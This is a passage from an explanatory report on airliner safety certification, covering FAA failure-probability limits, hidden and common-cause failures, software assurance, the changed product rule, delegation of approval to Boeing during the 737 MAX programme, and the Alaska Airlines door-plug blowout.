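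Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or worked wrongly. Each answer is a failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Many different broken parts can produce the same failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, ranks the conditions that affect safety in four classes.

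| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | How often it may happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | At least once in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | A few times in the life of the whole fleet |
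| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Never in the life of the whole fleet |

The limits are approximate. Data on component failures are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic limit. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

Choosing the class requires judgement. If engineers rate a catastrophic condition as major, the allowed probability becomes 10,000 times higher. They may also skip most of the analysis, because a design review and a good service record can be enough for a major condition in a familiar system.

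The design must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA accidentally dropped this requirement from the general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and the FAA restored it in 2024.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the catastrophic limit in the 1960s, when they were preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

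10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three premises are round numbers, and the last, that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic conditions, is the weakest. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. "Never in the life of the fleet" also applies only to one condition at a time. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the chance that a given condition at the limit ever occurs is about 6 percent. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is about six.

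Airliners evidently do considerably better in practice than the limit for catastrophic failure conditions requires. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, which is nearly 100 million flight hours if the average flight lasted two and a half hours. If every aircraft had 100 such conditions, each occurring as often as the limit allows, system failures alone would have caused about ten catastrophes that year. IATA counted eight fatal accidents from all causes.

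The FAA has kept the Concorde probability limits because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe. But those aircraft also had to survive any single failure, so their record supports the whole method and is only weak evidence about whether 10⁻⁹ is the right limit. The FAA warns that a design can meet the limit and still fail the rule if experience indicates that the failure in question can happen.

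### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose that two computers can each keep a vital control working, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. If their failures are independent, the probability of losing both is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1 percent of failures disable both computers at once, perhaps because they share a power supply:

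0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The design now fails 100 times more often than the limit allows. A third computer on the same power supply would not help, because the shared failure would disable it too. To meet the limit, no more than one computer failure in 10,000 could affect both computers. That share is too small to measure before the aircraft enters service, because a computer that fails once in 100,000 hours would have to run for a billion hours to fail 10,000 times.

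The FAA therefore treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the shared power supply would break the no-single-failure requirement whatever the probability. To find such links, engineers study each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, and trace the effects of outside events, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, across several systems. They also look for mistakes that could affect every channel, such as a design error or the same maintenance error on each one.

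Other inputs to the calculation can be just as uncertain. The FAA's guidance lists two figures for how often a flight gets into a condition that requires a stall warning, which tells pilots that the wing is about to lose lift. One figure, from observation in service, is 1 in 100 flights. The other, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 4 in a million, or 2,500 times lower. A calculation that multiplies by this rate could pass or fail depending on which figure is used.

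### Why testing cannot prove the limit

Flight tests cannot settle the matter either. If a failure occurs at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without seeing it is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that it would happen no more than 5 percent of the time if the rate were λ:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

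One aircraft flying without a break would need about 340,000 years to complete the test. All the world's airlines together would need about 30 years at 2025 traffic levels, and a single failure in that time would mean starting again with a longer test.

Showing that a component has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes only 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 units on a laboratory bench can complete in about four months. Engineers can therefore measure the failure rates of the parts and use them to calculate the risk for the whole aircraft, but the result is reliable only if their assumptions about how the parts interact are sound.

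Besides numerical analysis, regulators require designers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, and to show that the aircraft would survive. Duplicate systems, physical separation, failure warnings, parts that fail harmlessly and limits on how long a part may stay in service all help designers meet this requirement. Both the original and current versions of the FAA's guidance on rule 25.1309 treat numerical analysis as a supplement to the judgement of the agency's certification staff.

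The FAA no longer relies on probability for one type of failure, a jammed flight control, because manufacturers could rarely show that a jam was improbable enough. The 2024 rules instead require them to assume that a control will jam and demonstrate that the aircraft can still land. The exception is a jam just before touchdown, when there is no time to recover. In that case, the manufacturer must reduce the risk as far as practical.

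### Counting on the pilots

Many designs are safe after a failure only if the crew reacts correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on human error, so its method uses a yes-or-no judgement instead. If pilots can recognise the failure and deal with it without excessive workload or exceptional skill, the analysis may assume that they will. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

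A safety analysis that assumes pilots will respond correctly to a failure can leave out a large risk. Suppose that a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and becomes catastrophic unless the pilots intervene. If one crew in 100 reacts wrongly or too late, the catastrophic rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

It is reasonable to leave a crew error rate out of the calculation, because an invented figure would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate. Watching crews in a simulator is better, but the method is defensible only if manufacturers test their assumptions. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to check that the warning appears and that pilots notice it and can act in time, and to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. Congress had called in 2020 for clearer records of the response times that manufacturers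 assume, after the crews in both 737 MAX accidents did not react to MCAS as Boeing had expected.

### Software without a failure rate

Software fails when a situation arises that its designers got wrong, not because it wears out as a pump does. It will fail in the same way every time that situation recurs. Testing every situation is usually impossible. A system with only 64 on-off inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take more than 580,000 years to test at a million per second.

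Airliner software has to meet a standard for how its developers work. The US industry body RTCA published the standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance. DO-178C sets the amount of checking by the worst failure condition that the software could help to cause, and doesn't assign a failure probability to code. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

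Software developers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that serves none. At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, they have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to produce both outcomes of every decision. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an alarm that sounds if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

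This discipline catches many mistakes, but it does not show that Level A software causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. The probability calculation covers hardware failures and leaves programming errors to the development process. Running the same program on two computers does not protect against a mistake in it, because the mistake will affect both at the same moment.

The standard also cannot correct a bad specification. If engineers specify dangerous behaviour, well-tested code will reliably produce it. Under a separate standard, ARP4754, engineers check that the requirements for the aircraft and its systems are complete and correct. This check depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and testing the code cannot replace it.

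### Failures that nobody notices

A backup system gives little protection if it has already failed without anyone knowing. Suppose one of the two computers in the earlier example can fail silently, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, there is a 1 percent chance that it has stopped working. The average over the whole period is about half that, so the risk of losing both computers is roughly 0.005 × 10⁻⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is 50 times the limit, although the design had seemed ten times better than the limit.

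A hidden failure of this kind contributed to the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, in Thailand, which killed all 223 people on board. A thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, had deployed in flight. The FAA later ordered a third lock, so that it would take three failures instead of two to cause another such accident.

The 2024 revision made this lesson a general rule. Manufacturers must eliminate a significant hidden failure where practical, and otherwise minimize the time it can go unnoticed. Neither step is required if the system would meet the catastrophic and hazardous limits even with the hidden failure present.

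Stricter requirements apply when two failures could cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The total probability of the hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies, so a design cannot reach both of these limits at once.

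An example in the FAA's guidance shows what the new rule adds. One part fails silently at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. A second part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and its failure would be catastrophic if the first had already failed. The combined risk is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the old limit. But by the end of each 1,000-hour period, 1 aircraft in 250 would be one failure away from a catastrophe, so the design breaks the new rule. Checking the first part every 250 hours would make the design comply.

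The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant hidden failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome even where several more failures would have to occur before anything serious happened. The FAA moved the limit covering all these failures into its guidance as one possible way to comply.

The revision also makes certain maintenance checks a binding part of the approved design. The FAA cites the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 off California in January 2000, which killed 88 people. A poorly lubricated part of the mechanism that adjusts the tail had worn out, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

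An advisory group recommended common criteria for hidden failures in 2010, and EASA adopted them in January 2020. The FAA argued in 2024 that its version would cost almost nothing, because manufacturers already had to satisfy EASA and much of the rule was industry practice. If so, the FAA rule probably makes little immediate difference to the safety of new designs. Its main value is to legally prevent manufacturers from falling below that practice.

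### Old rules for new versions

Most new airliners are developed from older ones. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the changed product rule determines how much of the aircraft has to meet current requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate nearly everything again.

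Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a change to an approved aircraft design and the areas it affects must generally meet current requirements. If the change is not significant, the manufacturer can meet older requirements instead. Even if the change is significant, the manufacturer can use older requirements for areas it does not affect, and for affected areas where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold.

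The FAA adopted the rule in this form in 2000, in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, because manufacturers were producing fewer all-new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. Small changes had added up to aircraft that differed significantly from the originals but had not had to meet newer standards.

There are good reasons to keep older requirements for new versions of an existing aircraft. A system that has flown tens of millions of hours without trouble has a record that no new design can match, and replacing it could introduce new faults. Manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one required them to bring the whole aircraft up to date. Pilots also need less retraining when a new version works like the old one. Even the present rule takes work to apply, and Boeing raised the issue of administrative burden in comments on a later amendment, according to the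 FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

But the exceptions give manufacturers a reason to keep an old design in production. The 737 MAX descends from an aircraft the FAA approved in 1967, and the FAA let it keep an older arrangement of cockpit warnings. The exception for impractical changes is especially hard to defend over several generations. Each time a manufacturer puts off modernising a system, more of the aircraft comes to depend on it, so the next exception is easier to justify. The rule also relies on engineers to identify every area a change affects, although a new engine can alter how an aircraft handles and affect systems far from the wing.

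For the same reasons, the 2024 limits on hidden failures will reach older designs slowly. They apply to a new version of an existing airliner only if the change counts as significant, and even then the exceptions remain available.

The FAA set up a committee in April 2024 to review the changed product rule. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) formed working groups on the disputed points, including how to define an affected area and when compliance is impractical. Another group considered the worked examples in the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the guidance that manufacturers use to argue that a change is not significant.

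## Delegating approval to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the engineers who decide whether an American airliner meets the rules work for its manufacturer. The FAA authorises them to act on its behalf, a practice called delegation. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft's flight controls. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), most of the world's aviation authorities use delegation.

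The FAA delegates approval to manufacturers mainly for their expertise. A regulator that made every finding itself would need specialists in every part of an airliner, and most of them work in industry. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of a 2021 audit.

### From designated engineers to company units

Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work in the 1920s. For decades, regulators relied mainly on individual designees. Many were company employees, but the FAA appointed each of them, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. A 2005 rule expanded a different arrangement, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the FAA authorises a unit within a company to do this work. Boeing received its ODA in 2009.

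According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), members of an ODA unit must follow FAA policy and act independently of their employer when they make findings. The company must give them enough authority and make sure that their other duties do not interfere. But the company also selects, pays and manages them, while the FAA supervises the unit as a whole.

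This frees FAA engineers to concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design. But a unit member with doubts will usually take them to a manager at the company that wants the approval, and the FAA may never learn of them.

The FAA does not have to delegate any finding, and it can take back work it has delegated. It issues the type certificate itself and decides on special conditions and exemptions. But by 2016, Boeing's unit was responsible for 87 percent of the MAX's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress passed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more.

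### An aircraft that needed no simulator training

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which had new, more efficient engines. Airlines already employed thousands of pilots who flew the previous generation, the 737 NG. Boeing wanted these pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money.

Boeing had a large financial stake in the FAA not requiring simulator training for MAX pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines in December 2011 that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required this training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly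 $400 million.

The chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a design objective. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computer-generated airspeed reading, which the 787 already had, as a check on the measured speed. Managers refused because of the cost and because it could have led to simulator training.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX's engines were larger than the NG's, so Boeing had to mount them further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines tended to push the nose up. This made the control column easier to pull back, when the rules required it to become harder. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The software brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at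 the tail.

At first MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect there, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the acceleration condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without unusual acceleration.

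After the change, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to set off MCAS. The MAX had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later.

The House committee found that after redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse what single or multiple failures could now cause. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

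### Four seconds to respond

The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, but this rule does not cover less serious conditions. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. Both ratings are below catastrophic, so Boeing could use a single sensor. The House committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), however, describes the design as contrary to an FAA requirement. That is correct if an unwanted activation could be catastrophic, and the crashes showed that it could.

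Even the hazardous rating demanded little of the sensor. The limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's analysis had included a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The underlying failure could therefore be much more common:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour

This allows one failure every 10,000 hours. The review did not consider this a standard way to show compliance. The calculation also did not cover ordinary flight, where both accidents began and for which Boeing had used the milder rating.

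Both ratings depended on how quickly pilots would act. Boeing assumed that they would need one second to recognise the malfunction and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by the time they intervened, and Boeing expected them to correct this easily. MCAS would take just over nine seconds to move it the full 2.5 degrees.

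The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The review found no studies that supported using it for airline crews, and part of the figure dated from the 1960s, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the MAX also set off a stall warning and messages about airspeed and altitude, so the crew had to find the real problem among several alarms.

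Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It said it was not required to share them with the FAA.

### What the FAA knew

The House committee's findings and a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, summarised in Insurance Journal (2020), show that little information about MCAS reached the people who needed it.

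| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Boeing gives a technical briefing on the MAX | Staff see 482 slides, with two lines of text about MCAS |
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes over ten seconds to respond to MCAS | No sign that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | No sign that anyone told the FAA of the plan |
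| March 2016 | Managers approve the low-speed redesign; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agrees to the removal does not know of the redesign, although some flight-test staff know that MCAS has a wider range |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a member of the ODA unit raises concerns about false sensor readings | The unit member does not report them to the FAA |
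| After October 2018 | Boeing works on new software | Certification engineers review MCAS in detail for the first time |

The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Either way, pilots did not know that the system existed, and the FAA group that decided how much training they needed did not fully understand it.

The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes from the 737 NG, and Boeing did not list MCAS, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the project.

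### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

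A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times in a six-minute flight. This crew did cut power to the stabiliser, but MCAS had already moved it a long way, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to move it back with the hand wheel. The power then came back on, probably because the crew wanted to use the electric controls, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Nobody survived either crash, and together they killed 346 people.

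In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands and the design's reliance on one sensor. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-built, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report included too little about the crew. In the NTSB's view, the pilots had not used the electric stabiliser controls enough and had left the engines at high thrust, which let the speed build up. It also criticised the airline for not preparing its pilots to follow the instructions that Boeing and the FAA had issued after the Lion Air crash.

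The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The design was unsafe in either case, because the failure of one sensor should not have been enough to endanger the aircraft.

The dispute about the pilots is harder to settle. The crew that reached Jakarta showed that recovery was possible, but they had help from a third pilot who was free to watch and think. The NTSB is probably right that different actions could have saved the Ethiopian flight, but Boeing's safety analysis depended on ordinary crews responding correctly almost every time.

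### Was delegation to blame?

Official inquiries into the approval of the MAX disagreed about the delegation system. The DOT Special Committee (2020), a panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary, was the most favourable to it. The committee found the system sound and recommended improving it. It also doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would have made the aircraft safer.

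The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It suggested that a shortage of FAA staff had contributed to this, and it found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit.

The House committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, was the harshest. The committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that the FAA had become too close to Boeing. It documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it accepted that some of them broke no rule. In one, a unit member agreed to wait three years to repair an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was inoperative on more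 than 80 percent of MAX aircraft.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which still led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The auditors concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that unit members were independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to combine oversight of Boeing with their own certification work. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

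The disagreement is smaller when one considers which mistakes FAA employees would have avoided by doing the work themselves. They would probably have accepted the four-second assumption, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. An FAA official, rather than a Boeing delegate, decided to remove MCAS from the manual. That official didn't know about the redesign, although colleagues in another office knew some of the details. EASA, which had no stake in Boeing's sales, also missed the danger when it validated the design.

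Delegation did more damage by keeping information from the FAA. At least four unit members knew of the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. If FAA engineers had known, they might well have challenged the hazard rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the agency's technical staff would likely have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if they had been fully aware of MCAS. That analysis would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

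Boeing would have faced commercial pressure even without delegation. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the planned testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. But delegation exposed the FAA's representatives to this pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. The inspector general had found similar pressure at the time, but none of the cases it identified directly concerned the MAX.

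Delegation therefore seems to have been a contributing cause rather than the main one. Boeing's assumption about pilots and its use of a single sensor made the aircraft dangerous, and delegation made it less likely that anyone at the FAA would find out.

### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the ODA system but changed how the FAA uses it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve new members of an ODA unit, and the law prohibits company managers from interfering with their work. It also extends whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers.

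The Act also restricts delegation directly. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate findings about it until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Routine tasks are exempt. This rule would have applied to MCAS, because Boeing had rated some MCAS failures as hazardous. But a manufacturer that underestimates the effect of a failure may also persuade the FAA that the restriction does not apply.

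The FAA had already taken back some delegated work before the law passed. When it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it retained the compliance findings on the design changes, according to HSToday. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and the amount it moved the stabiliser among the safety issues it had to resolve. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training.

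Making the findings itself, instead of delegating them, did not fully protect the FAA from Boeing's influence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that during this work Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This is especially troubling because a mistaken assumption about pilots' reaction time had been central to the original approval.

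### The 2024 panel

The 2020 Act also required an expert panel to examine the safety culture and delegated work of companies that design and build large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the panel studied over 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held more than 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had reorganised its ODA by then. In 2021 it separated the unit's management from the design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to hear unit members' concerns. The expert panel found that these changes had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay decisions and furlough rankings. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them. The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors,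 the study of how people use equipment, and to pilots' advice on design.

These findings suggest that unit members' legal independence is not enough while their employer controls their careers. The interviews cannot show how often retaliation happened, and Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one.

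### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

In 2026 the FAA approved the smallest and largest members of the MAX family, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. It approved the MAX 7 first, on 3 August, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors, crew alerts and other novel, complex or safety-critical areas. These areas include those where it had known too little about MCAS. The FAA did not say which work it had performed and which it had reviewed, and reviewing Boeing's analysis is a weaker check than doing its own.

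The FAA required changes to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system. Boeing also had to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had earlier sought an exemption so that the FAA could approve the MAX 7 before this redesign, but withdrew the request in January 2024.

The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, four days after a final certification meeting. Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*, described the meeting as successful. The aircraft's test programme included nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, it was the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, which include additional safety assessments and human-factors evaluations.

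The Act originally barred the FAA from approving any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 family has never had one, because the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Boeing argued that different cockpits within the family could confuse pilots who flew several versions. In late 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in return for more limited improvements across the MAX fleet.

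The required safety improvements include an enhanced angle-of-attack system to deal with false readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The approval of the MAX 10 triggered the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and airlines must fit them to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

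## Checking that aircraft are built to the approved design

The FAA approved the MAX 10's design when it certified the aircraft in October 2026, but Boeing still has to show that each MAX 10 it builds matches that design. A production certificate lets a manufacturer build aircraft of an approved type under a quality system that the regulator has accepted. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before Boeing can deliver it.

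No regulator could watch all the work. Final assembly of Boeing's 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 separate processes, and thousands of other companies help make the parts. The FAA relies mainly on the manufacturer to check its own work, and audits samples of it.

### How a factory keeps track of its work

US rules require a quality system to cover 15 subjects, such as control of documents, tools, suppliers and faulty parts. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how this works at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. Each aircraft moves through ten assembly positions, with a written plan for every job. Mechanics record the steps they finish in a computer system, and quality inspectors sign off those that need a second check. If someone finds a fault, the plan stays open until another entry shows that the fault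 has been corrected.

When workers have to undo part of the aircraft that an inspector has already accepted, Boeing requires a removal record. This record cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for reassembly and specifies who must check the result. Without it, the system does not prompt an inspector to check the work again.

The manufacturer is also responsible for its suppliers' work. One of its main checks is the first article inspection, in which a supplier measures a part from its first production run against the design. If any measurement is wrong, the supplier must correct its process and inspect again. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that only one of the seven 787 fuselage sections had a complete inspection of this kind. One supplier did not do this inspection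 until the 534th section it built. The FAA did not require its inspectors to review these inspections, and the manager overseeing 787 production did not know they were missing.

The section with the complete inspection was the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevented errors, since a careful supplier may both inspect and build well. Boeing had to stop 787 deliveries for nearly two years in total, largely because of gaps where sections joined. The limit for these gaps was 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of printer paper. The rework led to losses of more than $5.8 billion.

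### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The plug, a panel 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filled an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The pilots landed safely 14 minutes later. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty.

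Twelve fittings keep the cabin pressure from pushing a door plug out, but they work only while the plug stays low in its frame. Four bolts stop it from rising. Boeing's engineers found that either of the two lower bolts alone would have been enough, as would the two upper bolts together. The NTSB found that all four were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* reports that the plug crept upwards over 154 earlier flights, by amounts too small for pilots to notice in their checks before take-off.

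| Date | What happened to the plug |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | Spirit AeroSystems, which builds the fuselage, closes the plug in Wichita with all four bolts in place |
| 1 September | Boeing workers in Renton find five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records that he has replaced the rivets; Boeing inspectors find them only painted over |
| 17 September | The request for access to the rivets reaches senior managers, with a note that any removal needs a record first |
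| 18 September | Someone opens the plug, which means taking out the bolts, and creates no removal record |
| 19 September | Someone closes the plug in the evening; a photograph shows no bolts in the three positions that are visible |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the rivet work |
| End of October | Boeing delivers the aircraft |

The inspector who signed on 20 September confirmed that colleagues had signed for every step of the rivet repair, but she did not look at the aircraft. No entry mentioned the plug, which was already behind the cabin wall. Boeing also had a partial stamp for unfinished jobs. If workers had applied it correctly, someone would have had to re-examine the area around the plug for defects, including open holes, which might have given the company another chance to find the problem.

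The bolts backed each other up, but workers removed all of them in a single unrecorded job. The later checks had the same weakness, because they all depended on someone having recorded the removal.

### A 50-page instruction

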